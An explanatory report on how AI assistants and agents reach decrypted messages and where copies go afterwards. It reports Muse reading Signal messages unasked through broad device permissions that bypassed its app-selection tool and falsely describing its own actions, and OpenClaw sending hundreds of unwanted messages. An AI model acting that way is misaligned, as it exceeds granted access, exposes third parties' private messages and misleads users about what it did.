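# Do AI agents with access to encrypted messages undermine end-to-end security?

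## What does end-to-end encryption protect, and where does its protection stop?

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys, so the service that carries the messages cannot read them. Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage use it by default. The Signal Protocol, the set of cryptographic rules behind Signal and several other messaging products, protects the daily conversations of billions of people, according to *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025). Before these apps began to adopt end-to-end encryption around 2011, most online services received users' data in readable form, and a hacker or a court order could expose it.

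Phone makers and messaging companies have added AI assistants that summarise chats, suggest replies and carry out tasks. To do this, an assistant needs the messages in readable form. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) examines whether that is compatible with end-to-end encryption. The answer depends on what the encryption is meant to guarantee.

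### One message from Alice to Bob

Suppose Alice types "the test came back positive" into a chat with Bob. The message is now on her phone as plaintext, meaning readable text. Her phone is an endpoint, a device or program where someone writes or decrypts a message. Any program on the phone with access to the app, the keyboard or the screen can read the message too.

When Alice presses send, the app scrambles the plaintext into ciphertext and sends it to the company that runs the service, whose servers pass it on to Bob. The company sees only ciphertext, as would an eavesdropper on the network, an employee with access to the servers, a hacker who has broken into them, or a stranger who receives the message by mistake. The company can usually still see the metadata: who writes to whom, when, how often, and how long the messages are.

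Bob's phone then decrypts the message with a secret key that the phone created and the company never had. The plaintext appears on his screen. Bob can now read it, and so can any program on his phone that has the right access.

End-to-end encryption keeps a message confidential between sender and recipient, and cryptographers define confidentiality more strictly than "nobody else can read the message". Under Knodel and colleagues' formal definition, someone who has the ciphertext and knows the message's length cannot guess any function of its content noticeably better than by chance. For example, an outsider must not be able to learn which letter the message begins with, or whether it contains the word "test". A summary is also a function of the content, so a company that received only the line "Alice has medical news" would learn something the encryption is meant to hide from it.

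The Signal Protocol also limits the damage if someone steals the keys. Connell and Schmidt explain this with an eavesdropper, Mallory, who records all the ciphertext and then copies the current keys from both phones. Alice's and Bob's apps regularly replace their keys with new ones computed from the old secrets and a fresh one. Nobody can run that computation backwards, so Mallory cannot decrypt messages from before the last replacement. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. Once the phones have agreed on another fresh secret, Mallory cannot decrypt later messages either, which is called post-compromise security. Neither property protects the old messages that an app keeps on the phone so that Bob can scroll back through them.

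### Whom the encryption guards against

A threat model describes who the attackers are and what they can do. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, by Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, contains one published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. It assumes that the attacker controls the entire network and can watch all traffic, insert messages and delete them. It also treats the operator of the messaging service as a possible attacker. Even a malicious delivery server should be unable to add itself to a group or recover the group's key, although it may learn who the members are and can block messages. Users must place more trust in the service that vouches for which key belongs to which person, because whoever controls it could impersonate a member. Some apps therefore let users compare key fingerprints by hand.

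Anyone who obtains data through the operator gets only ciphertext and metadata, because that is all the operator has. This applies to a government with a court order, a criminal who breaks into the servers with a stolen password, and a curious employee.

The two people and their devices are on the trusted side. Knodel and colleagues list what has to be true there: the app's code must be correct, the device must be secure, and the users must take adequate precautions. Alice relies on the messaging company for the code and on the phone's manufacturer for the device. (An earlier draft definition, Knodel (2023), in *Definition of End-to-end Encryption*, allows an "end" to be a user, a device or a set of devices, which leaves it unclear whether an assistant on Bob's phone belongs to his end.)

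The company that end-to-end encryption is meant to keep out also writes the app that does the encrypting. It could ship an update that secretly uploads every message after decryption, and the encryption would not prevent this. Knodel and colleagues argue that the encryption is still worth having, because a company that has chosen not to read messages has a reputation to protect, and because outside experts scrutinise popular apps closely enough to have a good chance of catching such an update. These are reasons to expect the company to behave well, but they are weaker than the mathematical guarantee that covers messages in transit.

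End-to-end encryption also depends on sound mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Quarkslab's *Triple threat signals ratchet goes post quantum* recounts that Signal added post-quantum protection to the start of each conversation in 2023 and announced it for the rest of the conversation in October 2025, and that Apple announced a similar change to iMessage in 2024. Signal mixes the new keys with the older kind, so an attacker would have to break both. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews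 and Portnoy, 2026) advises ordinary users to keep their software up to date.

AI assistants raise a separate problem because they work with text that the phone has already decrypted, which even a strong cipher no longer protects.

### How messages leaked before AI

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2025) writes in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* that end-to-end encryption protects plaintext in transit, with the large exception that the people in the conversation, or their devices, may share the text with anyone. Messages were leaking this way long before phones had AI features.

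The simplest way for an end-to-end encrypted message to leak is for the recipient to share it. Bob can screenshot Alice's message, paste it into another chat or read it aloud, and no technology can prevent this.

Backups are a less visible gap in the protection. WhatsApp has offered cloud backups without end-to-end encryption, and Apple does not apply it to most iCloud storage unless the user turns on Advanced Data Protection. The company that stores a backup without end-to-end encryption can read it and hand it over to a court. Alice cannot check which backup settings Bob has chosen. In February 2025, news reports said that the UK government had ordered Apple to provide access to end-to-end encrypted backups as well.

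Spyware on Bob's device gives an attacker the same access Bob has. Beurdouche and colleagues note that attackers often target particular devices to copy parts of their memory or run their own code, and that messaging apps often store messages unencrypted. Such an attacker can read those messages without breaking any encryption, and can also use the app to send messages in Bob's name. Beurdouche and colleagues recommend encrypting stored messages and, where this kind of attack is a serious concern, deleting them as soon as practical. They concede that, overall, there is no way to detect or prevent such a compromise.

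Someone who holds Bob's unlocked phone needs no technical skill to read his messages. Phone makers encrypt the data on a phone, but that helps little once the owner has unlocked it. A party to a civil lawsuit may also have to hand over a device.

Even ordinary features can leak a little information. When an app previews a web link, a third party may process the link to fetch the picture and headline, which strictly speaking breaks confidentiality. Signal lets users turn previews off.

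These exposures differ in scale. A screenshot requires someone to choose to share what they can see. Spyware requires an attack on a chosen target, and a seizure requires physical possession of the device. An unencrypted backup that is on by default copies the whole message history of every user who doesn't change the setting, including messages from people who never agreed to the backup. Of the older exposures, this is the most similar to an AI assistant that sends messages to a server.

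### What an assistant is, and why it needs plaintext

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions or trillions of numerical settings, called parameters, until its predictions are good. Running the finished model on a request is called inference.

When generating output, a model uses its parameters and the text in its context window. This text usually includes the user's request, standing instructions from the developer, and any other text the surrounding software has added. The model can't access Bob's chats unless a program puts them in the window. Once a message is there, any word in it can influence what the model writes.

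An AI assistant is a product built on such a model. WhatsApp's assistant, for example, is Meta AI, which ran on Meta's Llama model in early 2025. An AI agent is an assistant that also takes actions. Its software lets the model's output trigger operations, such as sending a reply or opening another app, then adds the result to the context window so that the model can use it to determine the next step.

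Suppose Bob returns to a group chat with 200 unread messages and asks for a summary. Software on his phone collects the decrypted messages and passes them to an AI model with an instruction to summarise them. If the model runs on the phone, the text can stay there. Knodel and colleagues consider this fully compatible with end-to-end encryption, as long as nobody uses the messages to train models on other people's devices. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) call it "less concerning" than processing on a company's server.

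Phones have limited computing power, though. In early 2025, the core model on Apple's devices had about three billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. Green points out that a top phone can cost $1,400, while many people own phones that cost a couple of hundred dollars or less and have vastly less computing power. Companies therefore send the harder requests to their own servers.

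Earlier encrypted services did not face this difficulty because their servers could deliver messages and store backups without decrypting them. A model has to compute on the content, which ciphertext by definition keeps confidential. If a model could extract a summary from the ciphertext, so could any eavesdropper. The phone can encrypt its connection to the server, but that protects the text only in transit, because the server decrypts it on arrival and works on the plaintext.

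In theory, fully homomorphic encryption offers a way out because it lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, but it is extremely slow. Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate from Zama, which develops the technique, of about $5,000 for each word that an average-sized language model produces. That figure dates from early 2025 or before, but Green, writing at about the same time, expected the barrier to last a long time. Some companies use sealed server hardware instead. Meta built such a system for WhatsApp's message summaries, aiming to prevent even Meta from reading the text. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes flaws that the auditors found and Meta then patched.

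### Reading, summarising and acting

An assistant's "access" to messages covers at least three activities, which put different things at risk.

When an assistant reads a message, software makes another copy of the plaintext. The risk depends on where that copy goes and who can access it. If it stays on Bob's phone, the messaging app already holds a copy there, and spyware on the phone could read either. If it goes to an ordinary company server, it can be accessed by the parties that end-to-end encryption was supposed to exclude: the company, its staff, anyone who breaks in and any authority that can issue a valid order.

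A summary is new text, so deleting the original messages does not delete it. If Alice has set her messages to disappear after a day, a saved summary of them may remain. A summary is also much easier to use than the original. Few people would read through five years of someone's family chat, but a page listing the illnesses, debts and quarrels in it takes a minute to read. Green expects AI systems to produce such "relatively compact but valuable summaries of our lives". Under the strict definition of confidentiality, a summary deserves the same protection as the messages it summarizes.

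An agent that can send messages can send the wrong one, or send a private one to the wrong person, and this risk depends little on where the model runs. The agent may do this by mistake or because the model treats someone's message as an instruction. Encryption doesn't prevent these errors, because the agent works through Bob's own app. In MLS, the basic participant in a group is the client, meaning the app with its keys, not the person who owns it. If an agent writes to Alice through Bob's client, her phone will correctly confirm that the message came from that client, but it cannot confirm that Bob wrote the message or knew about it.

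It would be unfair to blame an assistant for exposures that already existed. Even without one, Bob could forward Alice's test result, or his phone could have spyware on it. Comparing the same conversation on the same two phones, with and without a particular assistant, shows who gains the ability to read or misuse a message because of it.

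## How does an AI assistant get to read encrypted messages?

An assistant gets the text of a message from a source that already holds it in readable form. This can be the messaging app, the operating system that draws the app on the screen, or a file where the app stores old messages. Each route needs a different permission and exposes a different amount of text. The messaging app can detect that something other than its user is reading on only some of these routes. The other person in the conversation usually doesn't find out that an assistant has read the messages.

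### Features inside the messaging app

An AI feature built into the messaging app needs no permission from the operating system to read messages, because the app has already decrypted them. The company that makes the app decides what the feature passes on. WhatsApp offers several ways to use Meta AI, and they expose very different amounts of a conversation.

Bob can open a separate chat with Meta AI. Meta receives whatever he types there, including anything of Alice's that he pastes or forwards. He can also type "@Meta AI" in a chat he shares with Alice. According to WhatsApp, Meta AI then receives only the messages in that chat that mention it or that people share with it. Alice can see the mention and the reply, so she at least knows an assistant is involved.

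WhatsApp introduced summaries of unread messages in June 2025 as an option that is off by default. Once Bob has turned it on, he taps a button and his phone sends the unread messages to Meta's sealed server hardware. Nobody else in the chat sees that he has done this, even though a summary can send hundreds of messages. A mention sends a message or two to Meta's ordinary servers, and the whole group can see it.

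### Assistants that read the screen

The operating system draws every app's window, so it can capture what the window shows however well the app encrypts its traffic. Apple's feature for this is Onscreen Awareness, part of the Siri AI assistant in iOS 27. Google's equivalent is part of Gemini Intelligence on Android. Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026) quotes a post of 20 November 2026 by Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, which names both features and describes them as agents that "scan" the user's screen. *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the same post as saying that they do this to "answer your questions and do your bidding". Signal is a party to this dispute, but nobody disputes that an assistant has to read the screen to answer a question about it.

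Suppose Bob has Alice's message open and asks the assistant what to reply. The assistant receives her message and whatever else is on the screen, including names, times and earlier messages. It doesn't receive messages that Bob would have to scroll up to see.

Android has for years had separate settings for whether the phone's default assistant may use text from the screen and screenshots. When the user calls the assistant, Android can give it both. Android also notifies the app in front, so a messaging app has some chance of noticing, and an app can mark its window as secure to withhold its contents. Signal now blocks screenshots on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, and blocks them by default on iOS 27.

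On Windows 11 computers that support it, Microsoft's Recall saves a snapshot of the screen every few seconds when the contents have changed, extracts the text and lets the user search for it later. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 and postponed it after security researchers showed how easily other software could read the stored text. The version it released in April 2025 is off until the user turns it on, encrypts the snapshots on the computer, and requires a face, fingerprint or PIN before showing them.

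Bob agrees to Recall once, during setup. After that, Recall can save any conversation he opens, including messages that Alice has set to disappear. He can exclude particular apps, but Alice cannot tell whether he has. Windows does not notify a messaging app when Recall takes a snapshot, so the app can only block snapshots of its window in advance, as Signal did on Windows 11 in 2025.

### Notifications

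When a message arrives, the app decrypts it and gives the operating system a preview to display, so the text is now outside the app. On Android, an assistant can ask for notification access, which by default lets it read the notifications of every app on the phone. The user turns this permission on once in the settings.

This route exposes the sender's name and the preview text, which for a short message is the whole message. It does not expose the chat history or Bob's own replies. Over several months, though, an assistant with this permission could see one side of nearly every conversation he has.

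The messaging app creates the preview but can't detect which other programs read it, so it can only keep the text from them by leaving it out. Signal has a setting that makes notifications show only the sender's name, or neither the name nor the message.

A court case unconnected with AI showed that a notification preview is a separate copy of a message and can outlast the app. Privacy Guides' *Apple Releases Patch for the Signal Notification Issue* (2026) describes a trial involving Signal messages that investigators had recovered from an iPhone after its owner removed the app. The phone had kept the previews in its internal storage. Investigators found only incoming messages, because the ones the owner sent had never produced notifications. Apple fixed the problem in April 2026.

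Google told Android users by email that from 7 July 2025 Gemini would help them use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities even if they had turned off "Gemini Apps Activity", the setting that controls whether Google keeps a history of their conversations with Gemini. Until then, turning that setting off had also disconnected Gemini from those apps.

Many people took the email to mean that Gemini would start reading their WhatsApp chats. Google answered that the change let people send messages and make calls through Gemini without Google reviewing those requests or training on them. According to its help pages, Gemini could not ordinarily read or summarise WhatsApp messages, but the older Google Assistant or the Utilities connection could read out and reply to notifications, which might include those from WhatsApp. The alarm was therefore exaggerated, though not baseless. Google did not ask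 users to agree to the change, so anyone who objected had to find the setting and disconnect the apps.

### Accessibility permissions

Screen readers for blind people need access to the contents of a window, so the operating system gives them the text of every message, label and button, and lets them press the buttons and type. An AI agent that operates apps on a user's behalf needs the same access, and many agents request the same permission to get it.

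Unlike a screenshot, accessibility access gives the agent the exact text and lets it open another chat, scroll back through it or send a message. On a Mac, the user has to approve accessibility access for each program that requests it, and recording the screen requires a separate permission. An agent with both permissions can compare the text with the screenshot.

To the messaging app, an agent that reads through this route looks much like a screen reader, so refusing all such requests would lock out blind users. KBY Technologies' *Signal Blocks OS AI Agents; macOS 27.3 Full Disk Access Changes* (2026) reports that Signal says it can't keep assistants out on the Mac the way it does on phones.

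### Stored messages on a computer

Apple's Messages app on the Mac keeps its history in a database file that other programs can read without opening Messages. Apple has restricted this since macOS Mojave. MacRumors' *Apple Details Upcoming Privacy and Security Protections in macOS Mojave* (2018) reports that apps would need the user's express consent to open message history. Apple extended this requirement in the next version, macOS 10.15, in which the system enforces consent for access to files.

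Full Disk Access, the permission that opens the message database, also opens much else, including mail and backups. This route exposes more than any other because it reveals both sides of years of conversations. The messaging app cannot detect this, because reading a file does not involve the app that wrote it. Whittaker concedes that Signal's screenshot block is "incomplete" because it does not protect content that agents can reach through the device's files. This is mainly a problem on computers, since iPhones and Android phones normally keep each app's private files closed to other apps.

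OpenAI's ChatGPT uses this permission. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* describes a plug-in for Apple's Messages app that OpenAI announced on 20 August 2026. The plug-in lets ChatGPT read and summarise conversations, draft replies and send them. The user can approve each message or let ChatGPT send messages automatically. The plug-in also works in OpenAI's agent, ChatGPT Work, and in its programming tool, Codex.

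*ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the user installs the plug-in and then grants ChatGPT three macOS permissions: Full Disk Access, Accessibility and AppleScript, which lets one program give commands to another. The plug-in covers ordinary text messages as well as encrypted iMessages. OpenAI told Sataua that the plug-in relies on these existing macOS features and that Apple did not build a special interface for it.

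According to OpenAI, ChatGPT reads messages only when the user makes a request that requires them. If asked to summarise the conversation with one contact, for example, it would read that conversation. It does not index the whole history when the user installs the plug-in, and by default it keeps what it has read on the Mac.

OpenAI's limits on ChatGPT's access are stricter than the limits macOS enforces. macOS blocks ChatGPT from opening the message database unless the user grants it Full Disk Access. After that, macOS does not check whether the user's latest request had anything to do with messages, so the user relies on OpenAI's software to behave as OpenAI describes. Users rely on the makers of many other programs in the same way. The mobile security company Lookout told Sataua that AI apps had been asking for access to steadily more data over the past year.

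An assistant can read messages from people who never agreed to it. Paul Walsh, a security expert Sataua interviewed, pointed out that if he installed the plug-in, everyone who wrote to him on iMessage "will never be notified".

### Agents linked to the account

WhatsApp and Signal let users link a computer to their account. When Bob links one, it creates its own keys, and Alice's app then encrypts one copy of each message to him for his phone and another for his computer. An agent can take the place of that computer.

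OpenClaw, an open-source agent formerly called Clawdbot, runs on a computer the user controls and connects to WhatsApp as a linked device. Bob scans a code with his phone, just as he would to set up WhatsApp on a laptop, and the agent can then receive his messages and send messages as him. Because the agent holds its own keys, it is an endpoint in the sense used in the previous section, and it doesn't have to capture a screen or open another app's files.

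WhatsApp's servers record the additional device on Bob's account, and Bob can see it in his list of linked devices. Neither the record nor the list shows what the software on that device does with the messages. Alice sees an ordinary chat with Bob.

Apple doesn't offer this kind of link for iMessage, so OpenClaw works through a Mac on which the user has signed in to Messages. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to iMessage in early 2026. The agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. Boyd had granted the access deliberately but had not expected the agent to use it this way.

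### The Reuters tests of Muse

Meta's agent Muse combines several of these routes. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 for iPhones, Android phones and the web, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It also has a Mac app. Each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers, and acts on the user's devices through the permissions it has there. Users choose which apps to link, using a tool called Connector. By November, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times.

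*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation published on 18 November, draws on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done unasked. One employee, who used Muse on her personal phone, wrote that it had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal. "This seems like an extreme privacy violation," she wrote, adding that she had not given Muse access to other apps and did not recall being asked. A colleague replied that he had also received unexpected messages about apps he had not connected, and had then found that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

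Other posts described stranger messages from Muse. Along with its usual updates on fishing weather, it sent one man the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. It told others about childcare requests they had not made and products they had not ordered. Some employees feared that Muse was mixing up people's accounts.

Meta attributes many of these messages to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues in early November that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that Muse appeared to invent messages in response. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) treats this as confirmed, but Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances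 were invented or belonged to someone else.

Reuters passed the employee's description of the Signal reminder to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI on society, and worked with them to reproduce the access. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems.

On an Android phone, Muse retrieved the text through its permission to read notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used the accessibility tools and screenshots. In both cases it bypassed Connector, the tool in which users choose their apps, and relied on permissions it had received during setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone, which fits with iOS traditionally giving ordinary apps no general permission to read other apps' notifications or windows.

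These results show that Muse could access Signal messages on two common platforms through permissions that did not mention Signal. Bot Mutiny's *Muse reached Signal text through device permissions* (2026) notes that Muse did not break Signal's encryption. The results do not show how often Muse accessed messages unasked, because the testers told it to read them, but the employee reported that Muse had brought up her sister's message by itself. Reuters concluded that the problem was ongoing and could affect others.

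Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. The company told Ma that Android users must opt in to notification access, which isn't specific to Muse. It said that Mac users must click to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen.

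This is hard to reconcile with the account of the employee who found the Android permission on by default. One possible explanation is that Meta's staff use different versions of Muse from the public, as the company also told Ma. Another is that people approved the permission while setting up a new app and forgot about it. Even if Meta is right that users approved every permission, its answer covers only permission to read notifications or control a Mac. The employee complained that Muse had read her Signal messages, and neither of the prompts Meta describes asks about Signal. A user who sees a separate tool for connecting apps could reasonably assume that Muse can't read an app they haven't connected.

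### The columnist's iMessages

Muse had already caused a similar dispute in September 2026. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.* magazine, reported that Muse had read his private conversations in Apple's Messages app on his Mac, although he had declined to give it access. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) relayed the claim that Muse took both old and new messages "even if explicitly told not to". Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* stated more cautiously that Muse had "reportedly" read them without explicit permission.

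Meta denied a journalist's suggestion that Muse reads users' personal messages without permission. Andy Stone, the company's vice-president of communications, wrote that the Messages feature in Muse's Mac app was entirely optional, and that Muse can read the content of messages only after the user turns on both Full Disk Access and the Messages connector. *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу* (Сизов, 2026) includes his statement in Ukrainian translation.

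Manton Reece, a Mac developer, tested part of this. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding a few lines of code to his own app, which like Muse runs outside Apple's strictest restrictions, to see whether it could open the Messages database. macOS refused because the app did not have Full Disk Access. When he tried to go through another program that did have it, macOS displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably does not read the database without permission. An agent's account of its own actions is poor evidence of what it did, though, since Reece also noted that Muse at first falsely told Aten that it had read his notifications.

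Reece's test is good evidence about the database, but there are other ways to read messages on a Mac. Seven weeks later, Reuters found that Muse could read Signal on an Apple laptop through accessibility and screenshot permissions, without Full Disk Access or a connector. If Aten had granted those permissions during setup, Muse could in principle have read Messages the same way while the app was open on his screen. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility makes Stone's claim too broad if he meant every route and not just the database. Reece wrote that it is very hard to work out afterwards exactly what went wrong.

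### Apple's changes to the Mac

Apple responded before the Reuters investigation appeared. On 2 October 2026, it announced clearer warnings and more controls for when an AI agent asks for broad access to a user's files (MacDailyNews, *Apple to tighten Mac prompts when AI agents seek full-disk access*, 2026). The changes arrived in mid-November with macOS 27.3. *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access* (Pandey, 2026) reports that users can now give permission app by app and see a stronger warning before granting Full Disk Access. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes the update as splitting permissions that previously came as one.

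Apple also said that an update restricted the accessibility route and introduced permissions specifically for agents, according to Bot Mutiny. Reuters' Mac result may therefore no longer hold on an updated computer. Many Macs will not have the update yet, since KBY Technologies still described macOS 27.3 as a beta, or test version, on 21 November. Apple's change does not affect Android, where Muse used notifications.

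Requiring permission for each app would address much of the Meta employee's complaint, because the user would have to approve access to Signal specifically. But it would not involve the user's correspondents. On every route in the table below, one person gives permission to read messages from at least two people.

| Route | What the user allows | Platform | What the assistant can read | Can the messaging app notice? |
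|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in feature, such as Meta AI | A mention in the chat, or summaries turned on in the settings | WhatsApp | The messages shared with it, or all unread messages in a chat | Yes, the feature is part of the app |
| Screen reading by Siri AI or Gemini | The assistant's access to the screen | iOS 27, Android | What is on display | Sometimes, on Android |
| Windows Recall | Recall, turned on once | Supported Windows 11 computers | Everything displayed while Recall is on | No, but it can block capture in advance |
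| Notification access | One switch for all apps | Android (an iPhone blocked Muse) | Previews of incoming messages | No |
| Gemini's WhatsApp connection | On unless the user disconnects it | Android | Normally nothing, but notifications in some cases | It handles the messages and calls that Gemini starts, but can't see who reads notifications |
| Accessibility and screenshots | Accessibility and screen recording | Mac (restricted in macOS 27.3) | Anything the app can display | Not reliably |
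| Message database, as with ChatGPT's plug-in | Full Disk Access (the plug-in also needs Accessibility and AppleScript) | Mac | The stored history, with both sides | No |
| Linked device, as with OpenClaw | A code scanned with the phone | WhatsApp | Messages sent to and from the account | It sees another device, but not what the software does |

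## Where do messages go once an assistant has read them?

Suppose Alice sends Bob "the test came back positive" in a chat where messages disappear after a day. Bob asks an AI assistant how to reply while her message is on his screen. Nobody is attacking either phone, and the assistant does what Bob wants. A day later, the messaging app deletes the message from both phones, but by then there may be several other copies that it cannot delete.

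### From the screen to the server

The assistant's software puts Alice's message into the model's context window along with Bob's question, and may add information it has stored about Bob. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of what AI chatbots expose about their users, distinguishes two kinds of stored memory. Saved memories are facts the user has asked the chatbot to keep, while reference memories are facts the provider's software has inferred from past chats.

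The copy of a message in the context window is usually the shortest-lived. A model does not retain a conversation after it answers, so if Bob asks a follow-up question, the software has to supply the earlier text again. The conversation therefore has to be stored somewhere between questions.

When Bob asks an assistant about an encrypted message from Alice, a model has to read the decrypted text to answer. If the model runs on Bob's phone, this can happen on the phone. If the model runs on an ordinary company server, the company has a readable copy of Alice's message. The company may keep that copy for reasons that have little to do with Bob's question, such as detecting abuse or improving its products.

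### What Google keeps

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers the text a user types and also any screen the user asks about. Google treats a screenshot of Alice's chat like any other prompt. One question about it can leave these copies:

| Copy | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat saved with history on | Bob, Google's systems and, for some chats, human reviewers | 18 months by default. Bob can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit, or delete the chat sooner |
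| Chat with history off, or a temporary chat | Google's systems, and reviewers who check for safety problems | 72 hours under the October 2026 terms, about two months under the November terms |
| Chat that a human has reviewed | Google's reviewers, including outside contractors | Up to three years, even if Bob deletes the original |
| Chat that Bob sends as feedback | Google's specially trained review teams | Up to three years |
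| Memory drawn from the chat | Gemini, and Bob if he has the memory summary | Bob can delete the detail, or the chat it came from, at any time |

Human reviewers see only some chats. They judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to contractors, but a screenshot of a conversation can still show Alice's name and what she wrote.

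Google warns users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Bob can act on that warning, but Alice never receives it, even though the confidential information is hers.

If Bob sends feedback on an answer while history is off, Google also collects the previous 24 hours of his chats, including any content in them from connected apps. Gemini creates further copies when it operates Android apps for him, because it takes screenshots as it works. If Bob has left history on, trained reviewers look at those screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services.

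Google also trains its AI models on saved chats unless the user opts out. Training leaves no separate copy of Alice's message that Bob could find and delete, but models sometimes repeat passages from their training text. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a study of how chatbot companies handle conversations, recommends that the companies publish their safeguards against such repetition and the risk that remains. A model is much more likely to repeat text that appears many times in its training data, so a human reviewer is probably a greater risk to a single message from Alice than the trained model is.

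### The change to Gemini in November 2026

In November 2026, news outlets correctly reported that Google would keep Gemini chats for about two months even if the user had turned history off. *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Google's privacy page, revised on 16 November, and a Google blog post that announces the same period. The new limit is about 20 times as long as the previous one, which was 72 hours.

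The change applies to future chats, and Google is rolling it out worldwide over several weeks. On 17 November, the Gemini settings screen still showed the old 72-hour period. According to Сизов (2026), in *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*, the new two-month period also covers temporary chats, which Google still does not use to train its models.

Google says it needs the chats to respond to users, process feedback and protect "Google, its users, and the public". It gave the same reasons when the limit was 72 hours. It added that it was investing in safety as AI systems get smarter, but declined to tell Dellinger why it now needs two months. Even if a user turned history off to protect other people's messages, those messages now stay on Google's servers for weeks, where an intruder could steal them or a court could order Google to hand them over.

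McNeal (2026) reports in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* that the same update will let users keep their chat history without letting Google train on it. Until now, one setting, "Keep activity", controlled both, so users who wanted to keep old chats had to allow training on them. The new settings for history and training both start switched off for people who had turned "Keep activity" off, while history stays on for everyone else.

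Deletion periods also have exceptions. In the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis notes that a legal request to preserve data can override both the delete button and temporary chats.

### Why disappearing messages don't disappear

The timer on a disappearing message deletes it from the messaging apps on the two phones, but not from an assistant's records. Google states that deleting data in a connected app does not delete anything from the user's Gemini activity. If Bob shares Alice's message with Gemini and keeps the default settings, a message she meant to last one day can stay in his history for 18 months. A temporary chat shortens this to about two months.

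Alice never had a guarantee that Bob wouldn't keep her messages, since he could always have taken a screenshot. But people take screenshots on purpose, whereas Bob may not realize that he kept a copy when he asked the assistant for help with a reply. Even a considerate friend who would never deliberately save Alice's messages can do so this way.

People use disappearing messages partly to limit what a thief, an investigator or an angry ex-partner could later find on a phone. A copy in Bob's Google account defeats that purpose as much as one in the messaging app. It may be worse, because someone with his password could read it without the phone.

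An assistant's memory of a message is harder to trace than a copy of it. Gemini can draw on past chats to personalise its answers, and Google says this may include sensitive information. The software might infer from Bob's question that a close friend is ill, and use that months later in an answer about something else. The inference may not contain any of Alice's words, so a search for her message could miss it.

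Google has made such memories easier to inspect. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page where users can see, correct and delete what Gemini remembers about them. Google officially offers it to adults in the United States with a paid plan, though *Android Authority* found it working on a free account elsewhere. *Tracking Conversations* describes more limited controls in chatbots generally, which let users view and delete individual saved memories and turn inferred memory on or off.

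Only Bob has these controls. Alice can't see what his assistant has stored about her, and his messaging app can't notify the assistant that her message has expired.

### How other companies compare

Christakis, a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, compared the published terms and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood in February 2026. All five companies trained on consumer chats by default and reserved the right to have people read them. Only the Gemini app showed users a warning about human review.

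With at least two of the services, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer cancelled the user's training opt-out for that whole conversation. Another kept chats for 30 days if the user refused to let them be used for training and for five years if the user agreed, although the user could delete them sooner. Safety scores, which companies attach to chats when they look for abuse, could last seven years.

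The study covers what companies say they may do, and Christakis did not audit their systems. It also leaves out Meta AI and assistants built into operating systems, because the surrounding platform's rules affect those too. Many assistants that read private messages are of this kind, so the findings are a guide to common practice but may not match a particular assistant's terms.

OpenAI says it does not store on its servers what ChatGPT's plug-in for Apple's Messages app reads, unless the user chooses to save the conversation to the cloud. Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that OpenAI still processes the conversation. Alice's message can therefore pass through OpenAI's systems even if the company keeps no lasting copy.

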